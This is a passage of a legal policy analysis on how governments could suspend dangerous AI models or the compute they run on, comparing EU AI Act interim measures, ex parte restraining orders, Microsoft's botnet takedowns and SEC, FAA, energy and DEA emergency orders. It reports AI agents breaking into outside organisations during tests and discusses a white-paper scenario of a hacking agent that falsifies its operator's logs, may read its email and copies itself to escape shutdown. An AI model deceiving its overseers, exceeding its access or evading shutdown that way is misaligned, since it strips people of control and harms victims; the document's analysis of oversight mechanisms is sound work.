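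To get interim relief, the developer must have a plausible case and show urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge also weighs the developer's interests against the public's, and refuses relief if the developer fails on any of these points.

Urgency is often the hardest part for a business to prove, because EU judges usually assume that damages can make up for financial loss later. They make exceptions when the loss threatens the company's survival or would permanently damage its market position. The D.C. Circuit was more generous to Anthropic on this point. A start-up with one product might meet the European test, but a large developer with older models still on sale, as Anthropic had in June, could well fail it even if the measure was unlawful.

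A case brought by RT France, the French channel of the Russian state broadcaster RT, gives some idea of how long a court challenge can take. In March 2022 the EU banned the channel's broadcasts without hearing it first. RT France sued on 8 March, and 22 days later the court's president refused to suspend the ban. The court upheld the ban on 27 July, 141 days after the suit, and accepted that the urgency justified acting without a hearing. That was faster than the 200 days the D.C. Circuit took in Anthropic's case, but far too slow for a company whose only product is offline. In a very strong case, relief within days is possible because the president can grant a short pause before the Commission has replied.

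A customer would find it harder to sue than the developer would. Anyone the Commission's decision is not addressed to must normally show that it affects them directly and individually, and a business that is one of thousands using the same model would struggle to show that the decision singles it out. A customer could instead ask to support the developer's case, if the developer brings one.

### What users are owed

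Article 18 of the product law gives rights to the company but does not mention users. Under other articles, an authority can require a company to alert users at risk, and must inform the public if it withdraws a product because the company failed to act. But Article 94 of the AI Act incorporates only Article 18, so a developer's customers cannot assume that those duties apply when the Commission withdraws a general-purpose model.

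Under the Commission's July regulation, a business that builds its own product on someone else's model has a right to be heard only if its complaint led to a case against the developer and the Commission plans to close that case without a fine. The regulation gives the business no equivalent right when the Commission takes away the model its product depends on.

The DSA gives users more protection. Article 36 requires the Commission to publish its decision, so users can find out what it ordered. Article 51(3) goes further by giving them a chance to comment before the court case and to take part in it. Neither article requires anyone to notify each user individually, which the AI Kill Switch Act would require.

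### Whether the rules reach a compute provider

Articles 93 and 94 of the AI Act apply to a model's "provider", which is roughly what an American bill would call the developer. SpringLex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A cloud company is a provider of any model it sells as its own, but renting machines to another developer does not make it a provider.

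Under the definition in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the power to restrict a model also applies to its supply to the EU market, not to the computing itself. A developer could comply by cutting off European customers while still using the same machines to serve Americans or run internal research. Article 93 would be of almost no help against someone using a private model on rented machines to attack a power grid. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to the infrastructure that hosts it, but the duty to provide that access also falls on the developer.

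The product law comes a little closer to reaching a hosting company. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, a national authority can ask for a warning on a website or app, or for content to be removed from it. If the request fails, the authority can require online service providers to restrict access, including by asking a third party to do so, but this stops only access to the site or app.

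Article 51(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most promising route to suspending AI computing, because the DSA covers companies that host other people's data, including cloud companies. A court could restrict tenants' access to a cloud service if the cloud company had seriously and persistently broken the DSA. But most of the company's duties under the Act concern illegal content, and a tenant's dangerous workload would not by itself put the company in breach. A regulator that wanted to stop one tenant's machines immediately would need another law, probably national criminal or security law.

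### Use against AI companies by December 2026

The Commission has so far used its new AI Act powers to request information. In September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked selected developers, who were not named, for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. By mid-October it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests over the summer. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

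Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have requested a withdrawal under Article 93 or ordered interim measures against either company.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and both break-ins happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If those lawyers are right, the Commission would have trouble making the prima facie finding of a breach required for interim measures, however dangerous the test was. The remedy of keeping a model off the market would also not stop its developer from testing it.

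The Commission has a source of independent advice that US officials lacked in June. Its Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts can alert the AI Office to serious risks, and the Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. An alert from the panel could give a judge some assurance that a measure did not rest on one agency's opinion alone, but neither Article 93 nor the interim-measures rule requires the Commission to obtain one.

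## Temporary restraining orders and secret orders to hosting companies

Most of the AI measures discussed so far let an official stop a model first and leave the company to seek court review afterwards. To get a temporary restraining order (TRO), by contrast, the applicant must persuade a judge before anything stops. Since 2010, Microsoft has used sealed TROs, which the court keeps secret at first, to shut down criminals' servers at hosting companies. This is probably the closest established US practice to suspending compute.

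### What the applicant must swear to

Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs temporary restraining orders issued without notice to the other side in federal court (the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* reproduces the current text). The applicant must swear to specific facts clearly showing that it will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can respond. Its lawyer must also certify in writing what they did to give notice and why the court should not require it. If the judge grants the order, it must state the date and hour it was issued, describe the injury and explain why the other side had no notice.

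The Commerce Department would have struggled to write the lawyer's certificate in June. It was already in contact with Anthropic on the day it sent its letter, so it could hardly have told a judge that it had no time to call the company's lawyers. The certificate would be much easier to write for a case against an attacker who had rented machines under a false name.

In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), a white supremacist party had held a rally in a small Maryland town and announced another for the next night. Local officials made no attempt to notify the party before getting a 10-day order against further rallies from a state judge. The Supreme Court threw out the order because the officials had not shown that they were unable to notify the party. The justices added that a judge who hears only one side is poorly placed to find the facts or keep an order narrow.

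The order in *Carroll* had expired two years earlier, but the Court ruled on it anyway because the officials might seek another. A developer could cite that part of the decision if its own suspension ended before a court could rule. The rest of *Carroll* may help it less, because the case protects speech, and courts may not treat running a model as speech, especially if the model is breaking into a hospital's network.

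### Fourteen days and one extension

An ex parte TRO lasts as long as the judge sets, up to 14 days. The judge can extend it for "a like period" for good cause, and must record the reasons. Courts generally read this as allowing one extension, which makes the maximum 28 days unless the restrained party agrees to more. Google got the full 28 days in *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), a case against unnamed defendants it accused of computer crime. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued the TRO on 30 May and a week later extended it to 27 June.

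The rule, as given in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, also requires the judge to hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction at the earliest possible time, ahead of nearly all other business. Such an injunction can last until the case ends. At the hearing, the party that obtained the TRO must argue for the injunction, or the judge must dissolve the TRO. The restrained party can ask the court sooner to end or change the TRO, on two days' notice to the applicant, or less if the judge allows. The judge must decide that request as promptly as justice requires, but the rule sets no deadline in days.

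A temporary restraining order under Rule 65 expires unless the applicant acts to extend it, whereas an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would continue indefinitely if the company did nothing. The Supreme Court enforced the Rule 65 limit strictly in *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters* (1974). Two food companies had obtained a restraining order against a strike from a California court in May 1970. The union moved the case to federal court and asked the judge there to dissolve the order. He refused, and neither side took the matter further for months. When the union struck again in November, the judge held the union in contempt and fined it $200,000.

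The justices held that the TRO had expired long before the second strike. The lower court's refusal to dissolve it had not turned it into an injunction, and the union could reasonably assume it had lapsed. An ex parte order should last only as long as it takes to arrange a hearing. A developer under a similar order could restart its model on the fifteenth day without asking anyone, unless the judge had extended the order or granted an injunction.

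Some judges have written orders that weaken this protection. Justia's *Microsoft Corporation v. Premier Selling Technologies et al* reproduces a TRO that Microsoft won in 2015 in a dispute that did not involve botnets. The TRO would become a preliminary injunction 14 days after Microsoft served it, unless a defendant gave the court good reason to end it first. A cloud tenant who did not know about such an order could not respond in time, and would then face an order with no end date.

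A party normally cannot appeal a TRO, because it should expire before an appeals court could do much about it. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a judge had stopped a federal agency from dismissing a probationary employee, then extended the TRO until the official responsible testified. The Supreme Court held that a TRO that outlasts the limits in Rule 65 counts as a preliminary injunction, so the agency could appeal.

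The Court went further in *Department of Education v. California* (2025). In March 2025 a federal judge in Boston had ordered the department to restore grants for teacher training, and had extended the TRO once. On 4 April the justices voted 5–4 to treat the TRO as an appealable injunction and paused it, although its 28 days had not run out. The ruling favoured the government, whose appeal was still pending, but a developer could use the same argument against a suspension order that had the effect of an injunction but was called something else. The developer would still have to wait for the appeals court, so automatic expiry is more useful to it.

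### Microsoft's sealed orders

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control from a smaller set of servers. In February 2010 a federal judge in Virginia let Microsoft cut off more than 270 web addresses linked to the Waledac botnet without warning its operators. ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses* reported that nobody seemed to have tried this against malicious software before. ICANN's *DNS Abuse*, a set of slides from 2011, explains that the operators have a right to notice, but that giving it would let them move the botnet and destroy evidence.

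For its next target, the Rustock botnet, Microsoft went to the hosting companies themselves. According to Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011), the botnet relied on fixed numerical addresses, so cutting off its web addresses would not have been enough. Microsoft had to reach all the machines at once, before the operators could shift to new ones. On 16 March 2011, its staff and US marshals arrived at five hosting companies in seven American cities, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Rustock Botnet Takedown*.

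At one of the companies, Wholesale Internet in Kansas City, the visitors took hard drives and parts of the network under an order a judge had signed weeks earlier. Its chief technology officer, Aaron Wendel, told Krebs on Security (2011), a news site on computer crime, that he had never heard of Rustock until that day. Two anti-abuse groups disputed this, saying they had sent his company several reports. Microsoft did not accuse the hosting companies of complicity. The operation cut Rustock's spam to almost nothing that afternoon.

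Microsoft had used a trademark law, the Lanham Act, which lets a court order the seizure of counterfeit goods without notice and hold a hearing several days later. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, objected that a hard drive holds much more than the infringing material, and he wanted a separate remedy with privacy protections. The same objection applies to AI hardware, where one machine may hold the work of several customers.

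Later orders left more of the work to the hosting companies. A TRO usually binds only the parties and people acting with them, so Microsoft also relies on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts order outsiders to help carry out their decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* (2020) cites it alongside Rule 65(b) and the Lanham Act. According to Threatpost's *TrickBot Takedown Disrupts Major Crimeware Apparatus*, the October 2020 order against the TrickBot botnet allowed Microsoft and its partners to have the servers disabled, suspend all services to the operators and stop them from renting more servers. These terms are very close to those of a compute suspension order, although the target is different.

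Microsoft's orders usually also forbid the hosting companies to warn the defendants or publicise the order until they have fully carried it out. This secrecy has an obvious purpose and a natural end, unlike the secrecy orders in criminal investigations that can keep a cloud customer uninformed for months or years.

### Two cases from 2026

Fox Tempest was a service that helped criminals disguise malicious software as legitimate programs. Microsoft obtained a temporary restraining order against it from a federal court in New York on 8 May 2026, as Hoodline's *Microsoft torches Fox Tempest ring that put ransomware in disguise* (2026) reported from the court papers. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) announced the unsealing of the case on 19 May. The judge granted a preliminary injunction on 22 May, 14 days after the restraining order.

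The order told a hosting company, Cloudzy, and the domain registrar GoDaddy to keep the defendants from controlling a web address, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026). It also preserved the virtual machines, which are rented computers that share physical hardware, so a customer wrongly cut off under such an order would at least get its data back. To explain why the order was needed, the judge noted that Microsoft had revoked more than 200 of the defendants' certificates in October 2025 without stopping them.

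A month later in Miami, Microsoft sued the makers of two other malicious programs. *Amadey-StealC* (2026), Microsoft's notice page for the defendants, lists the filings by date. Microsoft filed under seal on 10 June, and the next day the judge granted the TRO and sealed the case. On 24 June Microsoft published notice of the case online, with links to the papers and instructions for responding. The judge issued a modified TRO on 25 June and a preliminary injunction on 7 July, 26 days after the first order.

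The public notice came on the thirteenth day of an order that could last 14 days without an extension. A defendant who first learned of the order then could not have used the two-day motion to dissolve before those 14 days ended. This hardly matters when the defendants are anonymous criminals who are unlikely to appear in court, but a business whose machines had stopped would lose the most useful protection in Rule 65. A compute rule could avoid this by requiring notice to the tenant as soon as its machines are off, because surprise is mostly unnecessary by then.

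The government can use the same procedure. In 2017 the Justice Department went to court over Kelihos, a botnet allegedly run by a Russian named Peter Levashov. The U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause*, also ex parte and sealed, rested on two statutes that let the government sue to stop fraud and illegal interception of communications. A compute emergency might involve neither fraud nor interception. If an AI system had escaped a test and copied itself to rented machines, the department's lawyers might have trouble identifying a law that someone was breaking or a defendant to sue.

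### The No-IP mistake

Of the orders Microsoft obtained, the one against No-IP went most badly wrong. No-IP is a Nevada company that gives a fixed name to a website or device whose numerical address keeps changing. People use the service to reach home security cameras, for example, but criminals were also using it to control infected computers. On 26 June 2014 a federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft temporary control of 23 of No-IP's domains (Paganini, 2014, *Microsoft Seized No-IP Domains, Millions dynamic DNS users affected*). Each domain contained a great many hostnames, the fixed names that belonged to individual customers.

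Microsoft planned to block the malicious hostnames and let the rest of the traffic through. When it took over on 30 June, its equipment could not handle the volume, and innocent customers lost their connections. No-IP had no advance warning. *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* (Ullrich, 2014) reports No-IP's complaint that Microsoft had never asked it to block the malicious hostnames.

The two companies gave very different accounts of the damage. Microsoft had listed more than 18,400 malicious hostnames. No-IP told Krebs on Security (2014) that it could find only a little over 2,000 of those still active, while some four million hostnames were offline. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) later put the damage at nearly five million hostnames and 1.8 million customer websites and devices. In a statement carried by MacSurfer's *Microsoft abandons No-IP malware case*, Microsoft blamed a "technical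 error" and conceded only that "some customers" had temporarily lost service.

No-IP had an incentive to give a high count of affected hostnames, and many of them may have been idle. But even if only a tenth were in use, the order cut off roughly half a million active hostnames to reach fewer than 20,000 targeted ones. The last users came back online "after nearly a week" (Lemos, 2014, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*). Microsoft apologised, and the two companies settled.

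A judge had approved Microsoft's actions in advance. The digital-rights group EFF blamed the one-sided hearing, since Microsoft had assured the court that it would let harmless traffic through and had suggested that there might not be any. No-IP could have corrected both points in a few minutes because it knew how many customers it had and how much traffic they produced. The judge had no other way to get that information.

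Microsoft's usual argument for secrecy justified keeping the order from the criminals. It was a much weaker reason for keeping it from No-IP, unless Microsoft thought the company would tip them off. An agency that wants a compute provider to stop one tenant could first speak in confidence to the provider's engineers, who could explain which other customers share the hardware and whether the provider can isolate that tenant.

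Rule 65's time limits did little for No-IP's customers. A 14-day order signed on 26 June could have run until 10 July, several days after their service returned. A motion to dissolve the order might have helped, but the rule lets the "adverse party" file one, which meant No-IP and not the owner of a disconnected camera. Rule 65 also normally requires an applicant to post security for the losses of a wrongly restrained party. Customers who aren't parties have no obvious claim on that money, and the federal government doesn't have to post security.

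### Why a court order may come too late

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity fast enough to stop a dangerous AI system. It adds that if private companies will not act voluntarily, "the realistic route to a shutdown runs through the courts". A judge could order the data centre's operator to switch off the machines, though this "would take time".

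Their example is an AI agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted for commercial hacking and runs on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The original developer has no control over the agent, so an order to the developer would achieve little. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm notices nothing and might sincerely tell the government that its system was behaving normally.

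Colgan and colleagues expect several delays. Officials may not know where the agent is, because running a model takes far less computing than training one, so many smaller sites could host it. It may also be unclear which authority can act. Even cutting the electricity might not stop the agent, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. An agent might use the delay to copy itself elsewhere (Heatmap News, *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI*, 2026). The white paper accepts that a shutdown probably won't work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it.

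Microsoft's cases suggest that preparing a case takes longer than getting the judge's order. In Miami the court granted the TRO the day after Microsoft filed, but Microsoft spent about six months planning the Rustock operation. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* explains that the company needs a comprehensive view of the criminals' infrastructure before it files, or the disruption may not work. AI has shortened some of that work. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) describes analysing the Amadey and StealC programs in minutes instead of hours or days.

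One day is still too long if an agent is attacking a power grid. Federal judges can already approve search warrants by telephone, and Congress could let them approve suspension orders the same way, with a judge on call and technical advice available. That might reduce the wait to an hour or two. For anything faster, an official would have to act first and bring sworn evidence to a judge soon after. This would resemble the sequence in California's plan, except that the government would have to start the court case.

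The Brown example also shows why a tenant should sometimes get no advance notice of an order. The firm in that example is innocent, but its agent can falsify the firm's records and might well read its email, so a warning to the firm could also reach the agent. That is a reason to withhold notice until the machines are off, but not for the following 13 days, when the firm would be trying to find out what its own system had done.

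## Federal emergency orders with fixed time limits: securities, aviation and electricity

Congress lets several federal agencies issue emergency orders without going to a judge, but sets time limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can stop trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a pilot or an airline immediately, but a separate body must decide within about a week whether there is an emergency. The Department of Energy can order a power plant to keep running for up to 90 days.

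These limits have worked unevenly. The SEC evaded its limit for decades until the Supreme Court stopped it, and the Energy Department has issued seven consecutive 90-day orders for one coal plant.

### Ten days without trading

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC suspend trading in a security, without first giving the company a hearing, if it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it. A suspension could originally last up to ten calendar days. The limit is now ten business days, normally two weeks, which is about as long as an ex parte temporary restraining order can last before a judge extends it.

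For years the SEC read the limit as applying to each order, not to the whole suspension. The U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) describes how the agency suspended trading in shares of Canadian Javelin, a company it suspected of issuing false press releases, from November 1973 to January 1975. After Canadian police began investigating possible manipulation of the share price, the SEC suspended trading again from 29 April 1975 to 2 May 1976, using 37 consecutive orders.

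Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the shares and had traded in them heavily, challenged the orders. An appeals court postponed his main argument because the SEC had offered him a hearing. He immediately asked for the hearing, did not get it, and sued again in April 1976. He argued his own case in the Supreme Court, and all nine justices ruled in his favor.

Justice Rehnquist, writing for six justices, held that ten days was the maximum for "any single set of circumstances". The SEC could not keep renewing a suspension every ten days by deciding that the public interest still required it. Rehnquist called even a ten-day suspension "an awesome power with a potentially devastating impact", and thought Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to allow indefinite extensions. The same law required notice and an opportunity for a hearing before longer measures, such as suspending a security's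 registration for up to 12 months.

In Rehnquist's view, the ten days gave the SEC time to prepare those longer measures or to ask a court for an injunction. When the SEC objected that injunctions take time and evidence to obtain, he answered that Congress had weighed this and decided that ten days was enough to gather the evidence. He also found that the SEC's practice of issuing successive orders, which dated from 1944, could not override the statute.

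The last order had ended two years before the Court ruled. The justices decided the case anyway because Canadian Javelin had "a history of sailing close to the wind" and the SEC might well suspend it again. A developer suspended only once would have less evidence that it could be suspended again. Anthropic, though, could have pointed to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

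### New facts and unstated reasons

Under *Sloan*, the SEC could issue a second order if it discovered a second, unrelated scheme. The agency's lawyer argued that the suspensions fit this exception because they rested on three separate grounds: manipulation, a change of management and overdue reports. The Court doubted that all three could independently justify a suspension, and noted that even if they could, 34 of the 37 orders had no new ground.

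That exception would be harder to police for AI. Researchers may find a new way around a model's safeguards every few days, and an agency could present each one as a new set of circumstances. A statute could require a new incident or a different kind of danger before a second order, so more evidence of the original problem would not be enough. The agency could still take that evidence to a judge.

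Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, agreed with the result but thought the majority had understated the abuse. The SEC had kept trading in one security suspended for 13 years. Its public notices contained only a standard sentence about the public interest, so investors could not tell whether a new order was based on new facts. When the agency finally agreed to hear Sloan, it required him to state under oath why its undisclosed conclusions were wrong, which Brennan called "obscurantism run riot". He feared the ruling would have no effect unless the SEC gave reasons for each order.

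A ban on renewing an order on the same facts works only if someone outside the agency knows what those facts were. The AI Kill Switch Act does not entitle a company to written reasons, so adding such a ban to it would achieve little unless Congress also required written reasons.

Justice Blackmun would have given the SEC slightly more leeway because he thought it might sometimes need a second ten-day order in a continuing emergency, for instance if it could not warn the public about suspected manipulation in time. But he agreed that a year of unexplained orders went much too far.

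The SEC had acted against the company, and Sloan had lost only the ability to trade shares he owned. A cloud customer may similarly lose access to machines because of an order addressed to its provider. Securities law let an aggrieved shareholder go to court, but H.R. 9917 would let only the company subject to an order petition for review.

### Life after the ten days

The SEC's power is still useful despite the time limit. On a single day in May 2012, it suspended trading in 379 dormant companies to keep fraudsters from using them. Anyone harmed by a suspension can file a sworn petition asking the SEC to end it early, but the SEC has no deadline for answering. This weak review is tolerable mainly because the suspension will soon end anyway.

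Trading does not always return to normal when a suspension expires. For shares traded outside the main exchanges, brokers generally have to complete a review of the company before they can publish prices again, and some never do. Similarly, a cloud provider might refuse to take back a customer after an order expires, especially if the customer is small and the publicity was bad. A rule on suspending AI computing would therefore need to specify whether the provider must restore service.

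Congress has allowed longer orders for emergencies affecting the market as a whole, but capped the total. The SEC can change trading rules for ten business days and extend the change if the emergency continues, up to 30 calendar days in all. In September 2008, it used this power to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall) of financial companies' shares. The SEC extended the ban once, and it ended after about three weeks. A cap on the total is easier to enforce than a ban on renewing an order on the same facts, because a court only has to count the days.

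### Five days to test an aviation emergency

The FAA issues the certificates that pilots, mechanics and airlines need to work, and it can suspend or revoke them. Normally it must hear the holder first, and an appeal pauses its order. In an emergency it can skip the hearing and make the order effective immediately. Even then, section 44709 of the U.S. Code requires the FAA to tell the holder the charges or other reasons before it acts.

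Before April 2000, no administrative body could review the FAA's claim that an emergency existed, according to *Practice and procedures* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reported that pilots' unions, airlines and other aviation groups supported a change that would provide due process "where now none exists". Congress gave the power to review such claims to the NTSB, an independent agency that investigates accidents and hears appeals from the FAA's decisions.

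| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
| The holder asks the NTSB to review the emergency | 48 hours after receiving the order |
| An NTSB law judge rules on the emergency | Five days after that request |
| The holder appeals against the order itself | 10 days after receiving the order |
| The NTSB gives its final decision | 60 days after the appeal |
| Either side seeks review in a federal court | 60 days after the final decision |

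A holder who used all the available time would wait seven days for a ruling on the emergency and 70 days for the NTSB's final decision. Both are within the 90 days that the Supreme Court accepted in *Mallen*. The law judge's ruling on the emergency cannot be appealed to the full board. The NTSB's *Practice and procedures* explains that a second layer of review would be difficult, if possible at all, to fit into five days.

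If the holder wins this first ruling, the FAA's order has no effect until the main appeal ends. Under the NTSB's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a holder who was still grounded could give up the fast timetable, perhaps to gather more evidence. A holder who had won a stay needed the FAA's consent to do so, because delay would then help the holder. California's lawmakers could adopt this rule to stop a developer from dragging out its case.

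### What the law judge may question

At this stage the judge assumes the FAA's allegations are true and asks whether they show that pausing the order during the appeal would probably compromise safety. But the current rule, reproduced by FindLaw, also requires the judge to admit suitable evidence, including affidavits from either side, on whether the emergency finding was proper. For example, an airline could show that it had already repaired the aircraft.

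The NTSB does not appear to publish regular figures on how often these petitions succeed. The test clearly favours the FAA because it assumes the alleged conduct happened, and most conduct that leads the FAA to ground someone sounds dangerous on that assumption. The aviation rules are therefore good evidence that an outside reviewer can decide within five days, but much weaker evidence that the review catches mistakes.

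The same test would be adequate for some compute orders. If an agency alleged that an agent had escaped onto rented machines, and the provider had since isolated those machines, a reviewer could assume that the escape happened and still conclude that the rest of the data centre need not stay shut. The test would have been much less useful in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the Fable 5 jailbreak was dangerous at all, because assuming the government's account to be true would nearly have decided the case. A reviewer of compute orders should be able to check the central technical claim, even if only by having an independent engineer try to reproduce it.

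The aviation statute might also help customers, because it gives the right to request emergency review to a person "affected by the immediate effectiveness of an order", a broader category than the order's recipient. An airline whose only repair contractor had lost its certificate might try to rely on those words, although the NTSB's procedures assume that the petitioner is the certificate holder. Similar wording in a compute statute would give a suspended tenant a reasonable argument for being heard.

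### Seven 90-day orders for one coal plant

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order power plants to run, or parts of the grid to connect, during an emergency. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, describe it as a power for wartime conditions and sudden emergencies. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) explains that a 90-day limit applies only to orders that may conflict with environmental law, and that the Department can renew those orders. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that filed a brief against the Department, dates the limit to a 2015 amendment.

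Consumers Energy had planned for years to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan on 31 May 2025. State regulators and MISO, the organisation that runs the regional grid, had approved the plan after concluding that new sources would more than replace the plant's output. Eight days before the closure, Energy Secretary Chris Wright declared an emergency and ordered that the plant stay available.

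The table lists the orders alongside the lawsuit. It draws on the Department of Energy's notices, such as *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), and the docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*.

| Order | In force | Progress of the challenge to the first order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 May to 21 August 2025 | Michigan and others petition the D.C. Circuit on 24 July |
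| 2 | 21 August to 19 November 2025 | The Department answers their objections on 8 September |
| 3 | 19 November 2025 to 17 February 2026 | The case continues |
| 4 | 17 February to 18 May 2026 | The D.C. Circuit hears argument on 15 May |
| 5 | 19 May to 16 August 2026 | The parties wait for a decision |
| 6 | 17 August to 14 November 2026 | The court sets aside the first order on 11 September |
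| 7 | 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027 | The court rejects the Department's attempt to overturn the ruling |

The seven orders cover about 630 days. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* reports that Consumers Energy had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open by mid-November (Walton, 2026), which is more than half a million dollars a day. A compute order would cause a different kind of harm, because it would force machines to stop, whereas these orders force a plant to run.

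The Department also answered objections to its first two orders only after those orders had expired. Anyone who wants to challenge an order in court must first ask the Department to reconsider it, and 30 days of silence counts as a refusal. Earthjustice's *Appellate Brief on DOE's Unlawful Orders* shows that the Department refused the first requests by silence and gave its reasons on 8 September 2025, after the first order had expired. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), which responds to objections to the second order, is dated 21 January 2026, two months after that order ended. The AI Kill Switch Act would also treat silence as a refusal.

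### The court's ruling and the next renewal

In the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), three judges unanimously set aside the first order. They held that section 202(c) applies when the Department identifies a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the Department rather than the states. A possible shortage was not enough when the Department had given no details of its likely severity, timing or location. Judge Pillard called the power "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to The Daily News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). Canary Media reported that at the hearing she had asked the government's lawyer what the limit on the power was, adding "I’m not sure that you have one".

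The D.C. Circuit ruled 476 days after the first order. By then the Department had issued its sixth order, and the judges had reviewed only the first. An agency that renewed a 14-day compute order for that long would issue 34 orders before the first ruling.

Within hours of the decision, Wright announced another order, for a coal plant in Washington state. On 13 November he issued the seventh Campbell order, while his request for the D.C. Circuit to reconsider was still pending. Howland (2026), in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, reported on 8 December that the court had denied the request. The original decision formally set aside an order that had expired more than a year earlier, but its reasoning makes the later orders hard to defend. Jones Day noted in June that the court had put the other challenges to such orders on hold until it decided this case.

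The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), which announced the latest renewal, stated that the conditions behind the original order "persist". *Sloan*'s rule does not apply to section 202(c), because Congress expressly allowed renewals. If it did, the Department would have come close to admitting that the renewal was unlawful. The Department also cites new evidence, including a winter storm in early 2026 that it says showed the need for plants like Campbell. Storms may well justify keeping a plant in reserve, but regional planners had considered Campbell's replacement for years, and a series of 90-day emergency orders is a poor substitute for that process.

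The Campbell orders reached a court because the law let affected parties other than Consumers Energy bring a case. Three states and a group of environmental organisations sued, and the company formally joined the case on the Department's side. Federal regulators have allowed the company to recover its costs from electricity customers across much of the Midwest, so it had less reason to challenge the orders. A compute provider whose government contract covered its losses might behave similarly.

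The Department also used section 202(c) in May 2026 for an order on backup generators at data centres. The order concerned the source of the data centres' electricity, not what their computers were running. Section 202(c) would be an awkward basis for suspending a workload, since its purpose is to relieve electricity shortages.

### The DEA's suspensions without a short deadline

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the doctors, pharmacies and wholesalers that handle controlled drugs. Under 21 U.S.C. 824(d), it can suspend a registration immediately if there is an imminent danger to public health or safety, but it must start proceedings against the registration at the same time. The suspension continues until those proceedings finish, including any review in court, unless the DEA withdraws it or a court dissolves it. The statute sets no deadline for the DEA's decision.

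Congress defined the danger fairly strictly, requiring a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious injury or drug abuse will occur without the suspension. But a strict test for starting a suspension does not limit how long it lasts. Anthropic's draft bill similarly sets a strict test but does not guarantee a quick hearing.

In May 2018 the DEA suspended Morris & Dickson, a drug wholesaler in Louisiana. A federal judge blocked the suspension within days, and the agency withdrew it but continued the case. In 2019 an administrative law judge recommended revoking the company's registration. The DEA took until May 2023 to accept the recommendation.

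The DEA's original suspension did not remain in force, so a wholesaler that the agency eventually judged unfit kept supplying drugs for nearly four years after the recommendation. If the suspension had remained in force, the company could have been shut for five years before the agency's final decision. A deadline for that decision would have limited the public's exposure to an unfit supplier, and it would also have protected the company from a long closure if the suspension had continued. An AI agency whose suspension order had been stayed would have the same reason to want a quick final decision.

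The statute does not provide notice or a hearing for the patients and customers of a DEA registrant, although patients can lose their prescriptions the same day their doctor loses a registration.

### When a deadline passes without a decision

A deadline for the reviewer can fail if missing it has no consequence. The aviation statute sets deadlines of five and 60 days for the NTSB's decisions, but does not make the FAA's order lapse if the NTSB is late. The NTSB has nevertheless run the five-day procedure since 2000, probably because its law judges do this work routinely and the question before them is narrow, neither of which is true of the D.C. Circuit.

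The railway statute *49 USC 20104* lets the Secretary of Transportation immediately restrict railway operations that pose an emergency. The order must describe the dangerous condition and explain how to obtain relief from the order. If someone petitions for review and the review is not complete within 30 days, the order lapses unless the Secretary decides in writing that the emergency still exists.

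A compute law would need something close to this after a missed court deadline. Thirty days is too long for a developer with one product, but Congress could shorten the period without changing the method.

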